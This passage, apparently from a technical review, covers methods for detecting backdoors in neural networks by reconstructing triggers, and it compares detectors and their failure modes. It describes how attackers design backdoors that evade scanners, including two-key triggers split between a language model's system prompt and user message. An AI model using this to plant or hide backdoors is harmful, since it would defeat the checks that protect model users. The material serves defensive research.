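A smoother search can still end at the wrong pattern if that pattern works just as well as the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, point to universal adversarial patterns, single alterations that fool even a clean model on many images. Neural Cleanse minimises the same kind of loss as an algorithm that searches for these patterns, so it can reach a low loss with one of them and never find the planted trigger. In one CIFAR-10 example, it returned a pattern that looked like an aeroplane, and the model classified images with that pattern as aeroplanes.

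Lukas and Kerschbaum's remedy is to make a copy of the suspect model and repair it with a small set of trusted images. The repair changes how the copy represents images internally while keeping its weights close to the originals and its classifications correct. If it works, the copy loses the backdoor but keeps most of the model's ordinary weaknesses. For each class c, the search then minimises

ℓ(c, f(x + T)) + ℓ(y, f*(x + T))

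where T is the pattern, f the suspect model, f* the repaired copy and y the correct class. The first term asks for a pattern that sends images to c in the suspect model. The second asks for the copy to classify the same altered images correctly. A universal adversarial pattern should fail the second condition because it fools both models, whereas a planted trigger can meet both.

The detector scores each class by how differently the two models respond and takes the highest score. The printed algorithm subtracts the copy's accuracy from the pattern's success rate in the suspect model, which would give an ideal planted trigger a score of about 0. This looks like a mistake, since according to the text such a trigger should score high.

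Lukas and Kerschbaum report results as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. For patch triggers, the new method beat Neural Cleanse at every attack strength they tried. When the backdoor worked on nearly all images, the method's AUC was 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 0.56 when the backdoor worked on 69% of images.

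The method also detected some triggers that a fixed pattern cannot reproduce exactly. For a trigger that imitates reflections in glass, the AUC was 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on ImageNet. Lukas and Kerschbaum attribute this to images becoming easier to push into the target class in general, so a fixed pattern can expose the backdoor without resembling the trigger. However, the ImageNet results come from very few models. In the patch experiments, they trained only three models per setting, repeated three times.

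The method did worst on triggers that were themselves adversarial patterns, with an AUC of 0.55 on ImageNet, although the backdoor worked on 46% of images. A likely reason is that the repaired copy remains partly vulnerable to such patterns, so the comparison no longer separates the planted trigger from the model's ordinary weaknesses. The method also scored at most 0.66 on a backdoor that an attacker with full control of the model's training had designed against it.

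Another limitation is that the method needs a good repair. If the copy keeps the backdoor, both models respond to the trigger, which steers the search away from it. If the repair damages the copy, the models may differ for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse on transformers

The original Neural Cleanse study tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Many newer image models are transformers, which cut the image into square patches and use a mechanism called self-attention to combine information from all of them. In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues planted backdoors in six kinds of network and ran Neural Cleanse on each. The table shows the anomaly indices.

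| Network | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ConViT (hybrid) | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Compact Transformer (hybrid) | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| ViT (transformer) | wrong class | 1.71 |
| DeiT (transformer) | wrong class | 1.31 |

Neural Cleanse failed on both pure transformers. On CIFAR-10, their anomaly indices were below the threshold of 2, and on traffic signs a clean class had a slightly smaller mask than the target class. Neural Cleanse did about as well on the hybrids as on the convolutional networks. These results are suggestive at best, because there is only one index per network and dataset, and Raj and colleagues describe the study as work in progress.

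In the six-layer network, the target class had a clearly smaller mask than the others after the first third of the search. In ViT and DeiT, progress was slower, and several classes ended with very small masks. The reconstructed triggers also often excited the wrong neurons. Of the 100 neurons that reacted most strongly to the planted trigger, 59% also reacted strongly to the reconstructed one in the six-layer network, but only 15% did in ViT.

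Raj and colleagues suggest searching over whole tiles rather than single pixels, because a transformer handles the image tile by tile and a trigger may be spread over several tiles. In support, they report that the reconstructed trigger was further from the planted one in ViT than in the convolutional network. This confirms that the pixel search did worse on ViT, but they did not build a tile search to test whether it would do better.

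A different kind of search, simulated annealing, has worked on transformers. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look for a solid patch by randomly changing the patch's position, shape or colours, keeping changes that help and, especially early on, some that don't. The method needs no gradients and can escape a local minimum.

They guide the search with a smoothed attack success rate. For each image, they compute the margin d, which is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. They then average 1 / (1 + e^(−λd)) over the images. If a change raises the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 but another class still leads, the ordinary success rate stays the same while the smoothed one rises, so the search can use partial progress.

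On vision transformers trained on traffic signs, the method separated models with patch backdoors from clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.0). Popovic and colleagues used 125 clean and 62 backdoored models for each combination of dataset and attack. Their models were different from Raj and colleagues', and searching only for solid patches is easier than searching for changes to any pixel. Still, the result makes it unlikely that every search would miss patch triggers in transformers.

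### Triggers that tolerate little variation

Reese and colleagues report that gradient search has more trouble finding backdoors that tolerate little variation in their trigger. Removing the mask may help a little because it removes local minima created by the formula, but it doesn't change how the network responds near the trigger. Comparing the model with a repaired copy rules out some wrong answers but still relies on gradients to find the right one. Simulated annealing avoids gradients, but it also works only if near misses score better than random patterns. Popovic and colleagues report their results by type of attack, not by how exactly the trigger has to match.

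Smoothing could help or hurt, since the noise that evens out the loss may also disable a sensitive trigger. In the closest test, Sun and Kolter trained the nine-pixel backdoor to stop working under noise. It then worked on 92.6% of ordinary images and 59.6% of noisy ones, while the normal version worked on 94.9% of noisy images. SmoothInv still produced patterns that worked on 88.8% of images on average. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model, the trigger still worked on most noisy images, and Sun and Kolter again gave the search the correct target class.

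## When the trigger is not a patch: filters, warps and input-dependent changes

Even a better search fails if its formula can't represent the trigger. The searches in Neural Cleanse, TABOR and their direct successors look for one fixed change that works on every image. An attacker can instead use a photo filter, a slight warp, or a change that a second network computes separately for each image.

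### What a mask and a pattern can express

The Neural Cleanse formula, which mixes each original colour value with a fixed pattern value, can imitate a few filters. If a filter turns every value v into 0.8v + 40, a mask of 0.2 and a pattern value of 200 have the same effect. But the mask has one value per pixel, shared by red, green and blue, so the formula can't reproduce a filter that changes red and leaves green alone. It also can't raise contrast, because turning v into 1.3v − 30, for example, would require a mask value of −0.3, and the lowest value allowed is 0.

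Even when the formula can imitate a filter, the mask has to cover the whole image. A mask of 0.2 at every pixel of a 32-by-32 image has size 205, compared with 16 for a small white square, so the outlier test is unlikely to flag it.

Warps such as WaNet's are harder still to reconstruct, because each pixel takes its new colour from its neighbours. Near the rim of a traffic sign, the same warp might bring red into a pixel in one photograph and grey sky in another, and no single pattern value gives both. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show in *BEAGLE* that the changes lie mostly along the outlines of objects, where people hardly notice them. Another attack, Bpp, rounds colours to fewer levels, so whether a value goes up or down depends on the value itself.

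In the input-aware attack (IAD), a network generates a different trigger for each image. The attack is designed to avoid a single pattern that works on all images, and Xu, Liu and colleagues explain in *BAN* (2024) that the attack's inventors tested whether one image's trigger would work on another.

For each type of trigger, Cheng and colleagues mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones and recorded how many of the 40 each scanner judged correctly. ABS, an earlier scanner, first looks for neurons that a backdoor seems to have taken over. Its filter setting replaces the mask and pattern with a linear change of colours.

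| Scanner | Patch, all classes | Patch, one victim class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter setting | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

With 40 models per column, any result from 35% to 65% could come from guessing. Neural Cleanse therefore did clearly better than chance only on the patch that worked on all classes. The filter setting of ABS was good at finding the Nashville filter, which is close to a linear change of one colour channel, but not the more complicated Toaster filter. BEAGLE had an advantage over the other scanners because Cheng and colleagues built each of its scanners from samples of the trigger type it had to detect.

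For one WaNet model, Neural Cleanse returned a pattern that worked, but it was as large as an ordinary feature of the target class and so did not stand out. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss, whose gradient leads to the large region of ordinary target-class images rather than the small, isolated region of inputs that activate the backdoor.

### Searching the network's internal features

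A trigger that looks different in every image may still have the same effect inside the network. The detector FeatureRE, from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), relies on this idea. It splits the network at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into a list of internal features, and the second part, B, turns those features into a class.

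Suppose there are only three features and the backdoor uses the third. Two triggered images might have the features (0.2, 0.9, 5.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 5.1). The first two features reflect what the images show. The third is nearly the same in both, and whenever it is near 5, the model picks the target class. The points that share a fixed value of the third feature form a plane, or a hyperplane when there are more features.

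FeatureRE looks for such a hyperplane by minimising

ℓ(y_t, B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · t))

The formula resembles that of Neural Cleanse, but here the mask m selects features rather than pixels, and t holds the values those features should take. Features can take almost any value, including values that no real image produces. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, to alter the images, and sets t to the average features of the altered images. Three limits apply:

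- The altered images must stay close to the originals.
- The selected features must vary little from one altered image to the next.
- The mask may select only a small share of the features.

Detectors for these triggers therefore assume that triggered images look much like the originals and share a few internal features, rather than that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor. They picked the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor and found that most triggered images activated these neurons to a similar degree, while clean images did not. This is reasonable evidence, but some separation between triggered and clean images was likely because they chose the neurons for their role in the backdoor.

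FeatureRE flags a model if the reconstructed backdoor works on more than 80% of images. It does not compare classes, so it does not need most of them to be clean. It averaged 93% accuracy in tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against attacks that included patches, filters, WaNet and IAD.

The method is slow because it searches each class separately and trains a network each time. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured 298 seconds for a ResNet-18 with ten classes. They estimated more than 400 hours for a model with 200 ImageNet classes.

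### Learning the space in which the trigger is simple

FeatureRE's network F can alter an image in any way that stays within the limits, so the search has little guidance about what form a trigger takes. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, bring back the mask and pattern but apply them in a different space:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ)

Here φ converts the image into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. A sepia filter, for example, computes each pixel's new red, green and blue values from the old ones. If φ instead describes each pixel by its brightness, hue and saturation, the filter sets hue and saturation to fixed values and leaves brightness alone, which a mask and pattern can express exactly. For an ordinary patch, φ can leave the image unchanged.

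The defender doesn't know which representation suits the trigger, so UNICORN learns φ and its inverse as two neural networks, together with the mask and pattern. Four limits keep the search in check:

- Converting an image and then converting it back must return nearly the same image.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The altered image must score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images.
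- The trigger must work through a small group of internal features, whatever the other features contain. To check this, UNICORN takes that group from an altered image and the rest from a different clean image, and tests whether the network still picks the target class.

The last limit keeps FeatureRE's idea. With it, the reconstructed triggers worked on 94% of images on average, compared with 65% without it. But it isn't enough by itself. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, accuracy on a filter backdoor rose only from 52.5% to 55%.

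The UNICORN paper tested its reconstructions on eight attacks, using CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Its detection test covered only three attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. UNICORN flagged a model if a reconstructed trigger worked on more than 90% of images.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
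| Filter | 52.5% | 55.0% | 97.5% |
| WaNet | 67.5% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

UNICORN found all 20 filter backdoors, while Neural Cleanse found 2. Neural Cleanse's patterns still worked on 64% of images in a model with this kind of backdoor, so its search partly succeeded, but not well enough to detect the backdoor. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. Wang, Mei and colleagues did not compare UNICORN with FeatureRE, so their results don't show whether learning the representation works better than searching the features.

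### Finding the normal features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both rely on assumptions about how a backdoor appears in a model's internal representations, although the defender has never seen one. The defender does have clean images. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, which uses these images to first find the features that the model needs for ordinary classification, then searches for the backdoor among the rest.

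The first step looks for a mask m over the features that minimises

ℓ(y, B(A(x) · m)) − ℓ(y, B(A(x) · (1 − m)))

where y is the correct class. The first term asks the model to classify clean images correctly using only the features in the mask. The second asks it to fail with only the features outside the mask.

In the second step, BTI-DBF trains a network G to alter images so that the features in the mask change as little as possible and the others change as much as possible, while the altered image stays close to the original. Neither step uses a target class, so one search covers every class in the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured a running time of 77 seconds on a ten-class ResNet-18, about a quarter of FeatureRE's time.

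Xu, Huang and colleagues plot image features to illustrate what they think is wrong with the earlier methods. In the plot, the images generated by FeatureRE and UNICORN lie far from those actually triggered by IAD. Reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, so the plot is weak evidence on its own, but both methods also missed many IAD backdoors in later detection tests.

BTI-DBF was designed to remove backdoors and clean inputs. When Xu, Liu and colleagues used it as a detector on CIFAR-10, it did well on two sophisticated attacks, finding 20 of 20 Bpp backdoors and 19 of 20 IAD backdoors, but it found only 7 WaNet backdoors. It did badly on the simple attacks, finding only 5 BadNets patches and none of the 20 Blend backdoors, whose trigger is a faint image mixed into the whole picture.

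They traced this to the first step, which doesn't limit the size of the mask. If the mask includes every feature, the first term is as low as it can be, and the second is the loss of a network that receives only zeros. With ten classes, that loss is about 2.3, the same as a blind guess, and the formula scores it as if the search had isolated the backdoor. In one BadNets model, the mask grew to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, leaving less than 2% of the features to search for the trigger.

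The remedy is an old technique, penalizing the size of the mask. With this penalty, the same method found 18 BadNets, 20 Blend and 18 WaNet backdoors, and it did at least as well as before on the other two attacks.

### Disturbing the weights

Even with the penalty, the search did not really separate a simple backdoor's features from normal ones. In a BadNets model, the features outside the smaller mask still classified clean images almost perfectly. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that newer detectors rely too much on backdoor features being strong and easy to separate. Their detector, BAN, also tests how the model behaves when its weights are slightly changed.

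BAN multiplies every weight w by (1 + δ), treats the biases in the same way, and searches for the values of δ that most increase the model's errors on clean images:

maximise ℓ(y, f(x; (1 + δ) · w)), with δ at most ε

On CIFAR-10, ε is 0.3, so no weight grows by more than 30%. In a clean model, the errors caused by these weight changes should be spread over many classes. A backdoored model contains a shortcut to the target class, so its errors tend to fall there. In a small test network, BAN sent 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class when the network had a backdoor, and 419 when it didn't. This comparison used only one model of each kind.

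The result varied considerably with the search's random starting point. BAN therefore combines the damaged weights with the penalised feature mask from the repaired BTI-DBF. It keeps only the features outside the mask and checks whether the damaged model assigns many clean images to a single class.

BAN assumes that a backdoor leaves a shortcut that small changes to the weights can activate, rather than assuming anything about the trigger. It never constructs a triggered image, so an analyst learns the likely target class but not what to look for in the inputs.

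Xu, Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on three network designs trained on CIFAR-10. The table adds up their results for the three designs, giving 60 models per column, and shows how many each detector flagged. A perfect detector would flag none in the first column and all 60 in each of the others. "BTI-DBF, repaired" is the version with the size penalty.

| Detector | Clean | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | IAD | Bpp |
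|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| TABOR | 0 | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR found no IAD backdoors, as expected from their formula. But on the two simple attacks, BadNets and Blend, they did better than FeatureRE, UNICORN and the repaired BTI-DBF. Someone who replaced Neural Cleanse with FeatureRE would have caught many more of the sophisticated backdoors but ten fewer plain patches.

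BAN also made no mistakes on 60 models (20 of them clean) trained on larger datasets, Tiny-ImageNet and a 200-class ImageNet subset. It was the fastest of the methods tested, taking 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 19 minutes on the ImageNet subset. Its search used 1% of the training set, about 500 images on CIFAR-10.

A harder attack, SSDT, uses a different trigger for each image and affects only one victim class. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which search one target class at a time, each found none of 20 such backdoors. BAN and the repaired BTI-DBF, which don't search class by class, each found all 20.

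BAN's developers produced these figures, and the comparison depends on the settings they used. When they ran FeatureRE with its published settings, it failed even on BadNets, so they loosened its limits. UNICORN flagged every model, including clean ones, with its published settings, so they changed those too. The developers of FeatureRE and UNICORN might have found better settings.

BAN is also sensitive to one of its settings, the weight of the penalty on mask size. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, the mask size falls from 7,898 at a weight of 0.7 to 597 at 0.8, and they used 0.75. They chose this weight without knowing which models had backdoors, but a small change in the data or network could shift the weight at which the mask shrinks sharply.

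### Building a scanner from captured triggers

Cheng and colleagues designed BEAGLE for defenders who have already caught an attack and saved some of the triggered images. BEAGLE uses these images to build a scanner that looks for the same type of backdoor in other models. It needs about ten triggered images from each of several backdoored models, some clean images, and a network that can generate realistic images. The other detectors in this section need no triggered images.

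BEAGLE first splits each captured image into a clean image and a trigger. It refines its estimates of the two in turn, using each to improve the other, until together they reproduce the captured image and the trigger also works on other images.

For patches and blended images, it describes the trigger by a mask and pattern. For filters and warps, it calculates each new colour value from the 3-by-3 block of old values around it:

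new value = Σ (weight × old value) + bias

The nine weights and the bias can differ from pixel to pixel. A simple filter needs only the central weight and the bias, while a warp puts weight on the neighbours. This transformation is far more flexible than a mask and pattern, with 30,720 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096 on a 32-by-32 colour image.

Next, BEAGLE groups similar triggers and records the average and spread of their properties. The new scanner penalises any reconstructed trigger that falls outside the usual range. For the polygon patches in TrojAI, the penalty on size is

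0 if the size is between 1,033 and 1,600, and 100 · |size − 1,317| otherwise

Neural Cleanse always prefers a smaller mask. This scanner prefers a mask about as large as the triggers that other attackers have used.

Cheng and colleagues added these penalties to ABS and tested the improved version on seven complex attacks, using CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. In total, the original ABS missed 249 of 370 backdoored models and the improved version missed 30. Accuracy on WaNet rose from 58% to 93% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 90% on ImageNet. The running time hardly changed, at two to three minutes per CIFAR-10 model and about 22 minutes per ImageNet model, not counting the analysis of the captured images.

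Simply applying the captured triggers to images and feeding those images to a new model was much less accurate, at 60% for patches and 58% for WaNet, though it reached 83% and 80% for the two filters. This difference makes sense because the Nashville filter is the same whoever uses it, while patches will probably vary between attackers.

BEAGLE does poorly against a type of attack if nobody has captured an example of it yet. Its patch scanner detected none of 20 WaNet backdoors, and its filter scanner detected 2.

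Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of the TrojAI programme, especially as models grew larger. But Cheng and colleagues point out that, in the image rounds, the organisers announced the types of trigger, their range of sizes and their possible positions in advance. Teams could therefore write a separate search for each type and flag a model if any search succeeded. A defender facing a new attack would not have this information.

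### More kinds of trigger, more false triggers

A network that could alter images without limit could redraw every picture as the target class, as could a Neural Cleanse search without its size penalty. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF therefore all limit how far an altered image may differ from the original. The limit must be loose enough to allow a filter, which changes every pixel, but tight enough to prevent redrawing.

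On CIFAR-10, the original ABS reconstructed triggers that worked on 42% of images in WaNet models and 20% in clean ones. With BEAGLE's more flexible formula, these figures rose to 94% and 80%. The gap was smaller, but the improved scanner separated the two groups better because its results varied less from model to model. However, the triggers it found in clean models came close to the 88% success rate at which it raises an alarm. Cheng and colleagues attribute the few extra false alarms to the formula's flexibility.

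Narrowing the trigger search reduces false alarms but leaves more backdoors undetected. In one TrojAI round, restricting Neural Cleanse to patches of the usual size reduced false alarms from 85 to 21 among 552 clean models, but increased misses from 7 to 16 among 92 backdoored ones.

Running several narrow scanners doesn't avoid the problem, because their false alarms add up. If six scanners each wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 26%.

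An average over many attacks can hide false alarms on clean models. In the comparison by Xu, Liu and colleagues, UNICORN classified 79% of the models correctly and Neural Cleanse 61%, but only one model in six was clean. At the same error rates, if half the models were clean, UNICORN would score 74% and Neural Cleanse 76%. BAN would score 98%, possibly because it doesn't search for changes to the image and so can't find a false trigger.

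## When a backdoor affects only some classes or needs two triggers

A search can use the right formula for the trigger and still miss the backdoor if it tests patterns on the wrong images. Neural Cleanse uses images from all classes. Suppose an attacker plants a white square that makes the model classify stop signs, but no other signs, as "no entry" signs. With 43 equally common classes, the square works on about 2% of the images. The search requires a pattern that works on 99%, so the pattern has to override the other classes too. That takes about as large a mask as in a clean model, so the outlier test doesn't flag the backdoor.

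This fits the BEAGLE tests, where Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing on patches with a single victim class.

To address this, Wang and colleagues proposed a separate search for each pair of classes, using only images of the victim class, but the computation grows quickly. N classes give N(N − 1) pairs, so the traffic-sign model needs 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. Their face recogniser with 1,283 people would need 1.6 million, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could cut the extra computation from a factor of N to log N, but they did not test one. This may be difficult, because a trigger with one victim class also fails on most images in a group of 20 classes.

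### Choosing which pairs to search

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who has a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown payouts, and must divide them between the best machine so far and the others. Each "arm" in K-Arm is a search, with one for every target class to find ordinary backdoors and one for every pair of classes to find class-specific ones.

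K-Arm begins with two rounds on each arm. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the images, or when it has failed to do so after ten passes through the data. After that, K-Arm runs one arm at a time. It picks an arm at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest score:

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

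The printed formula subtracts the first size from the current one. This must be a slip, since it would penalise progress.

Suppose that in ten seconds one trigger has shrunk from 3,000 to 2,000 and another from 1,100 to 1,000. The first scores 100 for its rate of shrinkage plus 50 for its current size, or 150 in total. The second scores 10 plus 100, or 110, so K-Arm continues with the first even though it is twice as large. Later, when all the triggers are shrinking more slowly, current size matters more.

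This gave the search time to reach the backdoor in the TrojAI model whose target class had an unremarkable trigger until the fifth round of searching. Such cases are common. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds. After two rounds of searching, the target class had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70% of the models. That share eventually rose to about 90%, but in the rest the target class never had the smallest trigger.

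Two additions make K-Arm faster and more accurate. The first discards unlikely pairs of victim and target class before the search. Training on triggered images leads the model to associate the victim class's ordinary features with the target class, so the target class tends to score fairly high even on clean victim-class images. K-Arm keeps a pair only if the target class ranks in the top quarter of classes on at least 90% of those images.

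The second addition runs each pairwise search in both directions. Two similar classes can have small natural triggers between them, but these triggers usually work about equally well both ways, while a planted trigger works in only one direction. K-Arm divides the score for one direction by the score for the other, which favours pairs whose two scores differ greatly.

At the end, K-Arm flags a TrojAI model if the smallest trigger it reconstructs has a size below 300. The table shows averages for TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, which included ordinary and class-specific patch backdoors.

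| Scanner | AUC | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | did not finish | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, dropping most classes early | 0.57 | 3,467 |
| TABOR | 0.57 | over 30,000 |
| ABS | 0.56 | 1,162 |
| K-Arm | 0.79 | 1,773 |
| K-Arm, discarding unlikely arms | 0.78 | 139 |
| K-Arm, with both additions | 0.90 | 278 |

Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm takes 62 to 99% less time than ABS and Neural Cleanse. Most of this saving seems to come from discarding arms, since plain K-Arm was slower than ABS in the table. The bandit method mainly improved accuracy.

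The time saved matters most for models with many classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs, and Neural Cleanse could not finish, at about two weeks per model. In a test of class-specific backdoors, the full version of K-Arm and ABS both judged all 13 ImageNet models correctly, but K-Arm took a little over an hour per model while ABS took four and a half days.

Discarding arms early also creates a weakness. Shen and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 backdoors designed to make K-Arm discard the target class. As they strengthened this evasion, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 70% and then 40%. The models' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71% and then 66%, which a buyer might notice.

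### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. A backdoor can change a label, make an object disappear, add one that isn't there, or shift a box to the side. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues) reduces all of these to pairs of victim and target classes by counting the background as a class. A pedestrian who disappears changes from "person" to "background", an invented one changes from "background" to "person", and a shifted box combines both changes.

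This still leaves far more possibilities than in a classifier. SSD, a common object detector, considers 8,732 boxes in a 300-by-300-pixel image, then discards unlikely and duplicate ones until about eight remain. The defender doesn't know which of these boxes the backdoor affects, or where in the image the trigger belongs. In TrojAI's tenth round, scanners built for classifiers averaged 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes.

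To narrow down the pairs of victim and target classes, ODSCAN first pastes random patches on or near objects of each class, averages the model's scores for each other class, and keeps the five pairs with the highest averages. In a backdoored model, a small trigger is enough to change the prediction from the victim class to the target, so even a random patch tends to raise the target's score.

For each of these pairs, ODSCAN searches for a trigger near the victim object, because most triggers don't work reliably from far away. It uses the candidate boxes before the model discards any, because discarding is an all-or-nothing step that provides no gradient. The search first pushes all the boxes towards the target class, then after a few steps concentrates on those that respond most. In one model with a backdoor that makes it detect nonexistent objects, no box had a high enough confidence score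 at that stage to appear in the output, but a few already stood out. Concentrating on them led to a trigger with a high success rate.

Some attackers train an object detector to ignore approximate copies of the trigger, so that only the exact form works. A search that can change any pixel may then settle on a pattern that resembles the trigger but doesn't activate the backdoor. ODSCAN restricts the trigger to a polygon and adjusts its shape by gradient descent. This rules out scattered patterns but still allows many outlines.

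Even so, the reconstructed trigger often works on only 50 to 70% of images. Clean object detectors also have adversarial patches that work on more than half of all images, so the success rate alone can't distinguish them from backdoored ones. ODSCAN's final check therefore also uses the model's confidence in the affected boxes.

Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on 594 TrojAI models, 290 of them backdoored. Its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification. A scanner that labeled every model clean would have had an accuracy of 0.51. On the hidden models of TrojAI's thirteenth round, ODSCAN had an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next-best entry.

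ODSCAN did much worse on backdoors that affect a whole scene, for example by relabelling objects of every class or filling the image with false ones. It judged every model clean in the tests reported in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which introduces a competing detector. These backdoors have no single victim or target class, so the way ODSCAN chooses class pairs doesn't suit them. Its search also assumed a patch of one solid colour, which cannot reproduce a chessboard pattern, and raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 did not help.

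*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) also criticizes ODSCAN for needing access to the model's internals and to training data. The data requirement is modest, since Cheng and colleagues assume about 20 clean images per class.

### Backdoors that need two keys

Some backdoors work only when two triggers are present. In a language model, these can be one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. In a visual question-answering model, they can be a patch in the picture and a particular word in the question. A search that changes only the picture will probably miss such a backdoor, because the patch does nothing without the word.

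*TIJO* searches for both parts together. Each word has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how the error changes as these numbers change. At each step, TIJO replaces the current trigger word with the one that minimises

(e_new − e_old) · ∇ℓ

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new words. This is the replacement that should reduce the error most, judging by the slope at the old word.

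The trigger in the picture is harder to find because the picture first passes through a separate object detector, which picks out 36 regions and describes each by a list of features. The detector may not select the region with the unfinished patch, or its features may hardly reflect the patch, so the gradient vanishes. TIJO therefore searches for numbers to add to the features instead of changing the pixels. On two-key backdoors, adding these numbers to all 36 regions gave an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for adding them only to the most prominent region.

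TIJO repeats the search for every possible answer and keeps the lowest error. A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then predicts from that error whether the model has a backdoor. The table shows AUCs on TrojVQA, a public collection of question-answering models. An "optimised" patch is one the attacker designed to produce particular features in the object detector.

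| Search | Word only | Plain patch only | Optimised patch only | Two keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | – | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| TABOR | – | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| TIJO, text only | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| TIJO, image only | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

TABOR detected single patches almost perfectly but did no better than chance when the backdoor also needed a trigger word. The best earlier method for these two-key backdoors had an AUC of 0.60, and it examined the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. The joint search also detected single triggers nearly as well as the specialised searches did, so a defender doesn't have to guess which kind of trigger to look for.

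The joint search did better on two-key backdoors with plain patches (0.97) than on those with optimised patches (0.86). TIJO also assumes that the object detector is clean, and its classifier needs known models for training (320 in the two-key test).

### Triggers hidden behind other features

A search can also reconstruct the ordinary features of a class instead of the trigger. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Neural Cleanse tended to return a face rather than the planted pattern on face recognisers. Some newer attacks exploit this. CASSOCK blends its trigger into the features of the victim class, while HCB requires a harmless feature, such as a smile, to appear along with the trigger.

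The first stage of Isolate Trigger, called Steps, pushes each image away from its correct class without specifying a target, to avoid reconstructing the target person's own features. It records which class the image ends up in and how quickly it gets there. If a backdoor connects a victim class to a target class, images of the victim should reach the target unusually fast. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the share of images that changed class was eventually over 20 percentage points higher for backdoored classes than for clean ones.

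Since Steps doesn't try each target class in turn, it took 0.53 seconds per face image, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse.

The second stage, Differential-Middle-Slice, works out where in the image the trigger might be. For each location i, it calculates

E_i = ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(x_i)‖

where x_i is the image x with a change at that location, f is the suspect model, and f_s is a model that the defender has trained on clean data. The difference is large where the suspect model reacts more strongly than the clean one. Sun and colleagues expect the face's own features to produce the strongest reactions, random noise the weakest, and the trigger something in between. They therefore keep only the middle range and search again within those locations.

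*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) suppresses the ordinary features of the class under test during the search. This leaves little that could give a clean class a high score, but the trigger can still raise the score of a target class.

The next table shows the share of backdoored classes that each method found. Sun and colleagues used Neural Cleanse with the improved search by Tao and colleagues.

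| Method | Signs, patch | Signs, stripes over whole image | Faces, CASSOCK | Faces, HCB |
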